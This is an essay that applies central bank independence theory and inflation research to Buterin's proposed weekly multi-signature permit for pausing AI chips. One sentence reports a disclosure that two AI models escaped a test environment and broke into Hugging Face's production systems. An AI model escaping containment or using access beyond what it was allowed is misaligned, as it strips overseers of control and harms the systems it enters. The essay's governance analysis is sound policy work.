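# Central bank independence as a model for protecting the holders of AI chip authorization keys

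## The proposal for weekly AI chip permits, and what an independent central bank is

An independent central bank sets interest rates without taking orders from the elected government. Economists and lawyers have studied this arrangement for decades, and it is the best-documented attempt to shield officials from political pressure. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a way to slow AI in an emergency that would put a new group of officials in a similar position. Industrial AI chips would run only while several international bodies kept signing a weekly permit. If the bodies stopped signing, most of the world's AI compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems) would stop too.

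Each of these bodies would hold a secret cryptographic key, called an "authorization key" here, and its members would decide every week whether to use it. Governments and companies with a lot to lose would pressure them. Nobody appears to have worked out in detail how the rules that protect central bankers would apply to these key holders, so most of the comparison is inference.

### Buterin's soft pause

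The idea comes from Buterin's (2025) essay *d/acc*, a reply to his critics. The title is his shorthand for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. People in AI safety had objected that this might be too slow. If human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, they argued, somebody would also have to slow down AI. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his earlier writing, and asked which regulation he would support if the risk was high and time was short.

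He was wary of most candidates. Legislators tend to write rules that fit the technology of the moment. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also exempt their own militaries, which he considered the likeliest source of a catastrophe. His first choice was therefore legal liability for those who build, deploy or use AI. He would add the chip permit if he became convinced that the world needed something "more muscular".

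The goal is a capability to cut worldwide compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, which gives people time to prepare. This temporary cut is the "soft pause". It would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted hardware chip into industrial-scale AI equipment and leave consumer devices alone.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign a permit. At least one of them must have no military affiliation.
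3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures. If one is missing, the equipment stops running.
4. The signatures name no particular device, so the same three serve every machine, and there is no practical way to authorize one without authorizing all.

Buterin adds an optional safeguard. The hardware would also require a zero-knowledge proof (a way of proving a fact without revealing anything else) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. This is presumably meant to prevent secret permits for favored users.

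He argues that the ability to pause would place little burden on developers until a warning came. The scheme would not require putting kill switches into laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries, and the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer hardware. He also argues that because compute has mattered through several generations of AI, a limit on it should stay relevant longer than a threshold for training costs. Inspectors could check compliance through random visits.

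For key holders, the most important reason to use a hardware lock is that it makes exceptions difficult. Exemptions are likely under a legal order to shut down, especially for armies, but a hardware lock with one signature for everybody leaves little room for them. Buterin contrasted this with export controls, which rely on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. He preferred to limit everyone equally.

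Buterin wrote that both liability and the pause button "have holes in them" and are stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He has continued to support the pause button. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reported that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on AI data centers, Buterin replied that the ability to cut compute by 90 to 99 percent would be better than a halt.

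The mechanism fits the goal imperfectly because an all-or-nothing permit cannot be set to cut computing by 90 or 99 percent. During a pause, only hardware outside the scheme would keep running, namely consumer devices and industrial chips built before the requirement began. There could be a lot of this hardware in the early years, and the lock would become more effective only as operators retired their older machines.

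### What follows from three signatures

The rule is short enough to write as a formula. Let *s₁*, *s₂* and *s₃* each equal 1 if that key holder signs in a given week and 0 if it does not. The chips run only when

*s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 1*

A single zero makes the product zero, so any one key holder can stop the chips, but all three must agree to keep them running or restart them. Buterin intends a pause to last one to two years, but the lock itself has no end date.

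A key holder can stop the chips simply by not signing that week's permit. Most regulators have to act to halt something, and opponents can stall them with lawsuits or by leaving seats vacant. But a lost key, a missing quorum or a court order freezing one signature would also stop the chips, just as a deliberate refusal would. A one-year pause would require some holder to withhold its signature 52 times in a row, with lobbying possible before each decision. By comparison, the committee that sets American interest rates normally meets eight times a year.

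Under Buterin's design, the members could face pressure from two directions. He does not distinguish between them, but they call for different protection.

The more obvious kind is pressure to keep signing after a warning. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If key holders had existed that week, some people would surely have asked them to stop signing, and every company and ministry that relied on AI would have had a reason to ask for one more week of permits. The losses from stopping are immediate and easy to see, while the harm it averts is uncertain and, if the pause works, never happens. Central bankers face similar pressure to keep credit cheap.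 Because a single refusal keeps the chips off, the people pressing for permits must win over every holder that would otherwise refuse.

Pressure to withhold a signature needs to succeed only once. A government that lagged in AI might lose little from a worldwide stop and gain from its rivals' losses. Extortionists might threaten the members of one body, or the members might come to favor a permanent ban that nobody had authorized. Because the signature is all-or-nothing, no state could switch off a rival's chips and keep its own running, which weakens some of these motives. It doesn't remove them, because some countries depend on industrial compute much more than others.

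Here protection is only as strong as the weakest of the three key holders. Insulation from governments helps the holders resist demands to keep signing, but it also makes an unjustified refusal to sign harder to correct. Central banks seem a poorer guide to this second problem, because a central bank that does nothing leaves its interest rate unchanged, while a key holder that does nothing causes the machines to stop.

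### The hardware and the political demand in late 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no chip on the market needs a weekly outside signature, and no legislature is considering such a requirement. Developers and lawmakers have instead focused on locating chips.

The closest idea in Congress came from Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and former particle physicist. Before any bill existed, he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing chips without a valid export license from booting up. The boot rule would have been a kind of permit, with one government holding the key. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a cosponsor, is milder. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft left out consumer hardware, avoided language suggesting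 mandatory kill switches, and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. It put off more invasive tools, such as throttling performance, until a feasibility study was done.

A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill lets the Commerce Department choose among about four mechanisms, including periodic audits and location signals, and requires exported chips to have one starting a year after enactment. By December 4, 2026, the bill was still not law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and the Senate Banking chairman, Tim Scott, had given the last approval they needed (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

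Industry has moved in the same direction, with some reluctance. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking. His account rests only on conversation. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

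On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. Details in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) suggest that this is far from a permit system. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips, but Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Checks that locate a chip by timing a signal's round trip are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They cannot show who is using the chip, and a well-resourced adversary might fake the result.

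Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which a chip sends out a cryptographically signed report about itself. A weekly permit would also require the chip to check a signature from outside and a mechanism to halt the chip when that signature is absent. Nvidia has rejected such a mechanism. In August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This objection is stronger against Buterin's scheme than against a switch for individual chips, since a flaw in a universal lock could stop every chip at once.

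Political demand has grown faster than the hardware has developed. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signers a day later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the full text. The signers write that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the statement.

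The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, and their text doesn't mention chips, permits or who should hold a key. They also don't all envision an international body. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signers, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. By Mowshowitz's account, some opponents see international tyranny in even the groundwork for a deal. Still, the demand for outside restraint has lasted beyond the summer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives and researchers in September urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose it. They lack an institution that could make that decision and keep to it.

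### What an independent central bank is

A central bank issues a country's currency and steers the short-term interest rate at which commercial banks lend to one another. That rate affects the rates on mortgages and business loans, and so affects spending, employment and prices. In a financial panic, the central bank also lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. It is independent to the extent that politicians cannot dictate these decisions. Independence is meant to keep governments from pursuing short-term popularity through policies that cause inflation later.

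Economists distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose one's own objective, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to meet an objective that others have set. The Bank of England has only instrument independence. The British government sets an inflation target, currently 2 percent, and the bank decides which interest rate will meet it. Many central banks fall in between, because the law gives them a broad objective and they choose the numerical target.

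A key holder would presumably be closer to the British model, with governments defining the danger and the members judging each week whether it had arrived. But its instrument is far cruder, because it can only sign or not sign the weekly permit, while a central bank can raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point and wait to see what happens.

Legal independence, the protection written in law, also differs from actual independence, the freedom from pressure that officials have in practice. A statute may promise a central bank governor seven years in office, but a finance minister may still force the governor out in the second year. Politicians can also put pressure on officials without dismissing them. Before the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, for looser monetary policy without changing the law.

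Countries that want an independent central bank usually copy a familiar set of features:

- Members serve fixed terms, often longer than an election cycle.
- The law gives the bank a narrow mandate, such as stable prices, which limits its power and lets outsiders judge its work.
- Members have for-cause protection: the government may dismiss them only for a serious reason such as misconduct, and a disagreement over policy does not count.
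- The bank pays its costs from its own income, so that a legislature cannot punish it through the annual budget.
- It publishes its decisions and the reasoning behind them.

The Federal Reserve, founded in 1913, is the central bank of the United States. Its seven governors serve terms of up to 14 years and vote on interest rates together with five of its regional bank presidents. The European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, under a treaty that forbids its decision-makers to take instructions from any government.

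Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, keep some of their reserves there and send their governors to its regular meetings, but the BIS does not set any country's interest rate. Its legal form is relevant here because it is already an international body with no military affiliation, and Buterin wanted at least one of his signatories to be such a body.

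## Deciding whether the signature should be delegated at all

Governments could keep the authorization keys. Ministers would decide whether to sign each weekly permit, and voters could punish them for a bad decision. Anyone drafting a charter for an independent key holder therefore needs a reason to prefer a less democratic arrangement. For central banks, economists found that reason in time inconsistency, a problem that affects even well-informed and well-meaning governments. The policy that is best to promise beforehand is often no longer the best to carry out when the time comes.

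### Promises that governments want to break

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic statement of the problem, and its plainest example is about houses in a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money. Builders foresee this and build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The government makes a sensible choice at every step and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, which a law against building would have prevented.

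Patents raise the same problem, but governments already bind themselves to honor them. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everybody copy it, yet a government that regularly allowed this would get fewer inventions. Kydland and Prescott stressed that their case against discretion did not assume that policymakers were "stupid or evil". Discretion means choosing what is best in the current situation, and people who expect that choice will adjust their behavior in advance.

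Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out what this means for inflation. A common version of the model has two equations. In the first, output *y* differs from its normal level *y\** only when inflation *π* differs from the inflation *πe* that people expected when they agreed on wages and prices:

*y = y\* + α(π − πe)*

The second measures society's loss:

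*L = ½[(y − y\* − k)² + βπ²]*

Here *k* is the amount by which society would like output to exceed its normal level, perhaps because taxes discourage people from working. The weight *β* sets how much inflation matters compared with output.

A policymaker with discretion takes expectations as given and chooses the inflation rate with the smallest loss, which requires

*α[α(π − πe) − k] + βπ = 0*

The public can do the same calculation, so it expects the inflation it gets. Setting *πe* equal to *π* leaves

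*π = αk/β*

With *α* = 1, *k* = 2 and *β* = 0.5, inflation is 4 percent and output stays at its normal level, because people expect that inflation. Lower inflation would not last. If people expected zero inflation, the policymaker would choose 1.33 percent to get some extra output. If they expected 1.33 percent, it would choose 2.22 percent. The process stops at 4 percent, where the harm from a little more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output.

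Neither paper proposed an independent central bank, as Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, pointed out in a speech (Nagel (2026), in *Central bank independence*). Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules that would be hard to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years.

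*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) introduced the proposal to delegate the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's *β* is 2 instead of society's 0.5, the formula gives inflation of 1 percent. The last column below measures every outcome by society's weight, not the banker's.

| Arrangement | Inflation (%) | Output above normal (%) | Society's loss |
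|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation promised and delivered | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Zero inflation promised and believed, then the promise broken | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Discretion | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Inflation-averse banker | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |

A government gets the best result if people believe its promise of low inflation and it then breaks that promise. People expect this, so they don't believe the promise. Delegating to an inflation-averse central banker works almost as well as making a binding promise.

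The inflation-averse banker does less to protect output from unexpected shocks. Suppose a shock would cut output by 3 percent after people have set their wages. A policymaker with society's preferences would let inflation rise by 2 points and hold the fall in output to 1 percent. The inflation-averse banker allows only 1 point of extra inflation, and output falls by 2 percent. With these numbers, the banker is still worth having unless shocks are very large, with a standard deviation above about 6.7 percent of output. Rogoff shows that, in general, the ideal banker puts more weight on inflation than society does, but not unlimited weight.

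Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* describes a way to avoid part of this drawback. The government can appoint someone with ordinary preferences and set an inflation target below the rate it wants. In the paper's example, an official who aimed for inflation of minus 4 percent would deliver zero and still respond to shocks as society would like. The result assumes, among other things, that unemployment in one year does not carry over into the next. It suggests that a charter for key holders could write the extra caution into the mandate instead of requiring a search for unusually cautious members.

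### A developer who doubts that a pause will come

No source appears to have applied this model to chip permits, so the following example and its numbers are only an illustration. A developer can spend 10 on a risky AI system that will earn 15 unless a pause stops it. If *p* is the chance of a pause, the developer goes ahead when

*15(1 − p) > 10*

which means when *p* is below one third.

Suppose the system would also do expected damage of 8 to everybody else. The project would then leave society worse off by 3, since 15 − 10 − 8 = −3, so the government would like to deter it by threatening a pause. But once the developer has spent the 10, letting the system run is worth 15 − 8 = 7 and stopping it is worth nothing, so the government keeps signing. The developer expects this and builds, as in the flood plain example. If the threat had been believable, the developer would not have built and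 no pause would have been needed.

Time inconsistency in the strict sense arises only when the expected damage is between 5 and 15. The system is worth building if the damage is below 5, and even a government with full discretion would stop it after the money was spent if the damage is above 15. Time inconsistency is therefore a poor argument for delegating the signature to prevent the worst outcomes, because a government that recognized such a danger would want to pause anyway.

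Buterin's soft pause would widen the range because it would stop nearly all industrial AI chips, so the government would also have to weigh the losses of every other user. If those losses came to 30, it would keep signing until the expected damage from the risky system reached 45. The threat to stop signing is less believable because the lock would affect so many other users.

Governments may also give too little weight to damage that would come after the next election. Suppose a single system would earn 15 but cause an expected damage of 30. A government that counted only a third of the damage would put it at 10 and let the system run. This shortsightedness is different from time inconsistency, and it can occur even when nobody is trying to deter a developer. It may well be the better reason for delegation, since it applies to the largest risks.

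The three-signature rule, by contrast, makes a pause more likely, because one refusal is enough. If the holders decided independently, each would need only about a 13 percent chance of refusing for the total chance of a pause to reach one third. In practice, their decisions would be correlated because they would see the same evidence and face the same governments, so each would need a higher chance of refusing.

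### Where the comparison with inflation fails

A central bank can earn trust by keeping inflation low year after year. Barro and Gordon asked whether the fear of losing that reputation could replace a binding rule. In their model, a policymaker who breaks a promise gains today, but the public punishes it by expecting high inflation in the next period. The threat of this punishment can sustain some rules, but generally not the ideal one, and it is weaker when the policymaker discounts the future more heavily.

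The example in the table gives a slightly more favorable answer because it measures the benefit of extra output differently. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 1.33 now and loses 4 in the next period, so they keep the promise if the next period counts for more than a third as much as the present one. This condition is easily met when the next period is a year away. Someone who discounts by 10 percent a year would still keep the promise if the next test came ten years later, but not if it came eleven years later.

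Occasions for a pause would be rare, perhaps decades apart, and there might be only one. A key holder would sign 52 permits a year, but until a pause was needed, a holder that had quietly given in to the AI companies would have the same record as one that was ready to stop the chips. A central bank can build part of its credibility through its own conduct, but a key holder's would have to come from its charter.

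The lock is also a poor deterrent because a pause would stop everyone's projects, harmless or reckless. A cautious company with a harmless project that costs 10 and earns 14 would give it up once the chance of a pause passed 29 percent, slightly before the reckless developer gave up at 33 percent. Legal liability, Buterin's first choice, avoids this problem because it falls on whoever caused the harm.

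Excessive caution also does far more harm here than in monetary policy. An overly strict central banker makes a bad year somewhat worse, as in the shock example, but an overly strict key holder could shut down most of the world's AI compute over a false alarm. The strictest of the three holders would decide. If each had an independent 2 percent chance per year of refusing without good cause, a needless pause would happen about once every 17 years. Rogoff's advice, to appoint someone more averse to the danger than society is, should therefore carry over only weakly, if at all.

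### Tucker's conditions for independence

A commitment problem alone doesn't justify giving power to unelected officials. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out seven conditions he thinks a democracy should require, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. He wrote them for national agencies in democracies, so applying them to an international key holder extends them somewhat beyond their intended scope.

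He also rejects the justification many people would give first, that the subject is technical. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, he notes that experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. By that reasoning, the difficulty of judging an AI model's dangers justifies having an expert panel, but not letting the panel hold a key.

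**A delegated power should have a goal that someone can specify and monitor.** Tucker (2020) wrote in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that "ostensibly committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all." Inflation fits this criterion well because statisticians publish a figure every month, and anyone can see when the central bank has missed its target. There is no such figure for preventing an AI catastrophe. If the members refuse to sign and nothing terrible happens, the pause may have worked or may have been pointless.

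Tucker met a similar difficulty with financial stability, because nobody had proposed a measurable target for the credit cycle. He proposed that politicians approve a level of resilience for the banking system and that the central bank maintain it. Governments could likewise list observable events, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, and ask the members only whether one had occurred. Outsiders with access to the evidence could then check the judgment, though not whether the pause did any good. That access may be hard to get. Tucker criticizes bank supervision as a "trust us" regime because supervisors will not publish what they know about individual banks, and developers would probably want similar secrecy about their models.

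**Settled public preferences.** Most people would presumably like to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely one is and how much computing they would give up to make it less likely. Even the AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not agree on who should do the pacing. Tucker contrasts environmental policy with financial stability on this condition, evidently because he thinks public preferences are settled enough only on financial stability. AI seems closer to environmental policy. Tucker would allow delegation only after a wide public debate, which has hardly begun for AI.

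**A commitment problem.** The signature meets this condition, at least for the middle range of dangers in the developer example. But Tucker observes that most of government has trouble committing itself, so the condition rules out few candidates. The commitment problem can also weaken with time. The economist Lawrence Summers told Tucker in 2017 that the standard argument for independent central banks loses force when inflation is too low rather than too high. Tucker replied that the problem was broader than that, because elected politicians would have struggled to provide the needed stimulus after 2008. It was unpopular with savers, and nobody would have trusted politicians not to inflate away the public debt. Key holders could face a similar objection to Summers's if AI became safer or dangerous systems no longer needed industrial chips.

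Tucker wants a delegated agency to have instruments that people confidently expect to work. Central banks had moved interest rates for decades before most of them became independent, but nobody has operated a worldwide chip permit. Engineers could run a drill to check that the machines stop, but no drill could show whether one or two years with little compute would leave the world safer afterwards. Tucker also wants a community of experts outside the agency who can judge its performance. AI safety researchers could fill part of that role, although they would have no past pauses to study.

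The hardest condition to meet is probably that the members make **no big choices about distribution, values or political power**. Buterin's all-or-nothing signature helps somewhat, since the members cannot spare one company and stop another. But a decision to stop would still take income from chip owners, their customers and their employees, and would hurt some countries much more than others. A quarter-point change in interest rates also helps some people at others' expense, but on a much smaller scale.

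Two of Tucker's rules for designing an agency strengthen the objection. The first is that the agency should not impose ruinous fines, and a year without revenue could ruin a cloud company more surely than most fines. The second is that the agency's rules should interfere with people's freedoms no more than its goal requires, which is why he objects to central banks placing general limits on household borrowing when less invasive tools are available. A general stop on computing would need very strong evidence that no narrower measure would work.

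Two of Tucker's conditions for delegation are a legislature able to oversee the agency and a society able to reward its officials with esteem. An international key holder would answer to many legislatures or to none. On the second condition, Tucker thinks economists too easily assume that an official given a rule will follow it. In his account, officials do so if they value the respect of their peers and the public for fulfilling their mandate more than they value popularity or their next job. Central bankers have such peers and meet them regularly. Key holders would begin without any, and a member who prevented a disaster by stopping the chips could expect more blame than esteem.

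The signature clearly meets only the condition about commitment, so applying this list strictly leaves it with elected politicians. Tucker calls political control "sensible" for functions that cannot satisfy his principles, whatever efficiency might be lost.

A narrower delegation would do better. Governments could decide in advance which events call for a pause and how long it should last, and leave the members to certify whether those events had happened. This would make the goal easier to monitor and return the largest choices to elected officials. It would not settle what the public wants or prove that pauses work. Delegating only one of the three keys would not limit the risk, because the holder of any one key can impose a pause alone.

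Another argument against letting ministers hold a key comes from monetary policy. Tucker points out that the power to create money is also a power to tax, since surprise inflation reduces what the government owes. An executive that controlled it could raise money without asking the legislature, so he concludes that the elected executive is the last group that should have it. Similarly, a president or prime minister with a chip key could threaten to halt an industry, and perhaps extract favors in return for not doing so. This is a good reason to keep the key away from the head of government, but it does not establish that the holder should also be independent of the legislature.

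### Attempts to extend the central bank model

Tucker thinks technocrats should give up some of their existing powers. Alan Blinder took the opposite view two decades earlier in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997). He had worked on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and then as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. He recalled that White House discussions might begin with the merits of a policy but soon turned to interest groups and the "message", while his colleagues at the Fed considered partisan talk bad manners.

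Blinder gave three reasons for the Fed's independence. The least important, he thought, was that monetary policy is somewhat technical. Monetary policy also takes a long time to work, so it needs patience. And fighting inflation brings unemployment before it brings benefits, which tempts politicians to put it off. He then noticed that the same reasons apply to much of health, tax and environmental policy, which briefly made him doubt the case for independent central banks. But he decided that the country might use the model more widely, and sketched a federal tax authority whose members would serve fixed terms and design the details of the tax code after Congress had set its goals.

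A chip pause fits Blinder's reasons for delegation well, especially the last. But he also set conditions. He thought technocrats should not make decisions that rest mainly on value judgments, and he was uneasy about delegating policies with identifiable winners and losers. Such policies attract the most lobbying, which is a reason to leave them to experts, but they also need the most political judgment. He called this "a genuine dilemma" and did not resolve it. He and Tucker disagree most clearly about tax policy, which Tucker names as an example of what independent agencies should not decide.

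Blinder also insisted that elected authorities set the goals, appoint the officials and keep the ability to reverse their decisions in extreme cases. "Delegated authority must be retrievable," he wrote. A charter for key holders could provide for this through its rules on override. He conceded that scientific evidence seldom settles a policy question and that unelected experts have ideologies too. Both concessions matter more for AI than for interest rates because the key holders would have so little evidence.

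Blinder's most encouraging example for key holders may be the commission that Congress created to choose which military bases to close. Members could not agree on whose district should lose its base, so they let a nonpartisan body draw up a list and voted once on the whole list. Blinder inferred that legislators are sometimes glad to give up power when the task is to distribute pain, though in this case Congress kept the final vote.

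The European Union's Emissions Trading System is a more recent example, from climate policy. It requires power plants and factories to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the supply. A steelmaker that invests in cleaner furnaces is counting on permits staying scarce. Once it has built them, politicians can please other companies by issuing more permits, and the steelmaker cannot recover its investment. Companies that foresee this will invest less, as in Kydland and Prescott's examples.

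Marcu, López Hernández and Romeo (2023) asked in *EU ETS Post-2030* whether a European Central Carbon Bank should manage the EU's carbon market. The Polish research group KOBiZE/CAKE later proposed an independent carbon bank, modeled on a central bank, and urged the EU to include it in the market's 2026 review. The bank would manage the supply of permits, carbon removal credits and high-quality international offsets. The group argued for it mostly as a way to keep the market liquid and prices stable as permits grew scarcer, and less as a way to hold politicians to a promise.

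Carbon Pulse's *BRIEFING* (2025) reported in July 2025 that the European Commission had dismissed calls for a carbon central bank. The EU relies instead on a mechanical rule called the Market Stability Reserve. For example, if the number of permits in circulation falls below 400 million, the reserve may release up to 100 million more, according to EPICENTER's *Carbon Theatre* (2026). This is close to what Kydland and Prescott recommended, except that the rule has not been especially hard to reopen. The Commission proposed an amendment in April 2026, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member governments.

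A larger change followed on July 17, 2026, when the Commission proposed slower emission cuts after 2030. S&P Global reported that the package would also give manufacturers additional free permits worth 6 billion euros. Before the proposal, the climate think tank E3G had warned that politicians might weaken the system as a short-term economic fix, and dozens of investment organizations had asked for predictability (Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*). The Commission may have had good reasons for easing the burden on industry, but the episode fits what the theory of time inconsistency predicts when elected authorities keep control.

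Carbon permits are only one case, but a discouraging one for chip keys. They have a measurable quantity, a market that has operated since 2005 and a parliament to oversee whoever manages them. A weekly chip signature has none of these, and a single decision would put far more at stake. A mechanical rule would be difficult too, because nobody has a measure of AI danger that could trigger a pause the way a count of permits triggers the reserve.

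Tucker's explanation of why Britain's Labour Party made the Bank of England independent suggests what might persuade a reluctant government to delegate the signature. A party that voters and lenders distrust on inflation has more to gain from giving up control of interest rates, since lenders then charge less for the risk. The country with the most AI compute is in a similar position, because others will suspect it of planning to exempt itself from any pause. Although it would give up the most by letting an outside body hold a key, it would also gain the most credibility when asking its rivals to accept the same arrangement.

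## What independence has achieved for central banks

If governments are tempted to break their promises about inflation, countries with independent central banks should have lower inflation than countries without them. Economists began testing this around 1980, which required them to measure independence numerically. Many have found the expected link, but they disagree about how large it is, where it holds and how much of it comes from the law.

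### Scoring a central bank's law

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built the index that most later ones follow. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for four periods between 1950 and 1989 and scored 16 kinds of provision from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.5, and a term under four years 0. A rule that the governor may be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy, a form of for-cause protection, scores 0.83. They coded only the text of the laws, not how governments applied them.

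They then combined the provisions, using weights they considered plausible. The table works through their codes for two countries in the 1980s.

| Part of the law | Weight | West Germany | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's appointment, term and dismissal | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Who makes policy and who wins a conflict | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Priority of stable prices among the bank's goals | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
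| Limits on lending to the government | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

West Germany had the highest total of any country. Its law made price stability the main goal and gave the central bank final authority over it. It lost points partly because nothing in the law stopped the governor from holding another government office.

Limits on lending to the government receive half of the weight. A government that can borrow freely from its central bank can have the bank create money to pay its bills, regardless of the governor's views on inflation.

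Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini had published a rival index in 1991, with 15 features. They distinguished political independence (the bank's ability to pursue its goals without interference) from economic independence (its ability to use its instruments without restriction). Only nine features appear in both indices, so a country's rank could depend on which index a researcher used.

Davide Romelli, an economist at Trinity College Dublin, has since merged the two and added provisions on the bank's finances and its duty to report. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) extended the scores to 155 countries and the years 1923 to 2023. His index has 42 criteria in six groups of equal weight, so limits on lending now count for a sixth of the total instead of half. The average score rose from 0.49 in the 1970s to 0.69 in the years 2018 to 2023. The trend continued even as politicians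 complained more about central banks. According to a summary from the Frankfurt research institute IMFS (2026), reforms have raised legal independence in 35 cases since 2016, while independence has declined in 7.

The scores still depend on who assigns them. *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) compared several legal indices, most of them descended from the 1992 index, and found "striking differences" in their scores for some of the same central banks.

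### How long governors keep their jobs

Argentina's law protected its central bank governor from dismissal over policy, and scored 0.83 on that measure. But by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed. From 1950 to 1989 the average governor lasted about 13 months. American law scored zero on dismissal, yet the head of the Federal Reserve changed only about once every eight years.

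Cukierman and colleagues used the turnover of governors, measured in changes per year, as a sign of actual independence. A government that replaces governors often has many chances to pick a compliant one, and a governor who expects to leave before the next election has little reason to plan beyond it. They thought the serious damage would begin between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, or an average tenure of four to five years. No industrial country averaged more than 0.2 over the four decades, while more than half of the developing countries did. Yet the median score on the index of legal independence was about a third in both groups, and across all countries the rank correlation between that index and turnover was zero.

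Turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence. A governor may keep the job for decades by never causing trouble, and the three economists suspected this had happened in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. Politicians can also weaken a central bank without removing anybody. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence* (2026), link populism to an erosion of legal independence without dismissals of governors.

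Cukierman and his coauthors built a third measure by asking monetary specialists in 23 countries what happened in practice, for example who usually won when the bank and the government disagreed. In a regression with all three measures for 22 countries, the specialists' answers and the turnover rate helped to explain inflation, but the legal index did not. The sample is small, and the specialists knew their country's inflation rate when they answered, which may have influenced their answers.

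### What the inflation studies found

Early studies compared long-run averages among rich countries. Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini looked at 18 countries and found lower inflation where the central bank was more independent, though only for some of their measures and some periods. In 1993 Alesina and Summers compared 16 OECD members. According to Nagel's summary, the countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and their growth was neither weaker nor more volatile. Rogoff's model would predict a worse result, because its inflation-averse central banker does less to cushion output against shocks. A comparison of averages across 16 countries cannot establish whether independence caused any of these results.

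With a wider sample, Cukierman and colleagues got a divided result. To keep a few hyperinflations from dominating, they replaced each inflation rate *π* with

*D = π / (1 + π)*

so that inflation of 100 percent becomes 0.5. Among industrial countries, a full point on the legal index went with a *D* lower by 0.06. Suppose a country had 8 percent inflation and Norway's score of 0.17. By this estimate, a law as strong as West Germany's would go with inflation of about 4.5 percent.

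In developing countries, the legal index explained none of the variation in inflation, but the turnover of central bank governors explained a good deal. One extra change of governor every four years was associated with a *D* 0.07 higher, the difference between 20 percent inflation and 31 percent. The paper concludes that some developing countries had elaborate legal protections for their central banks but broke them when tempted.

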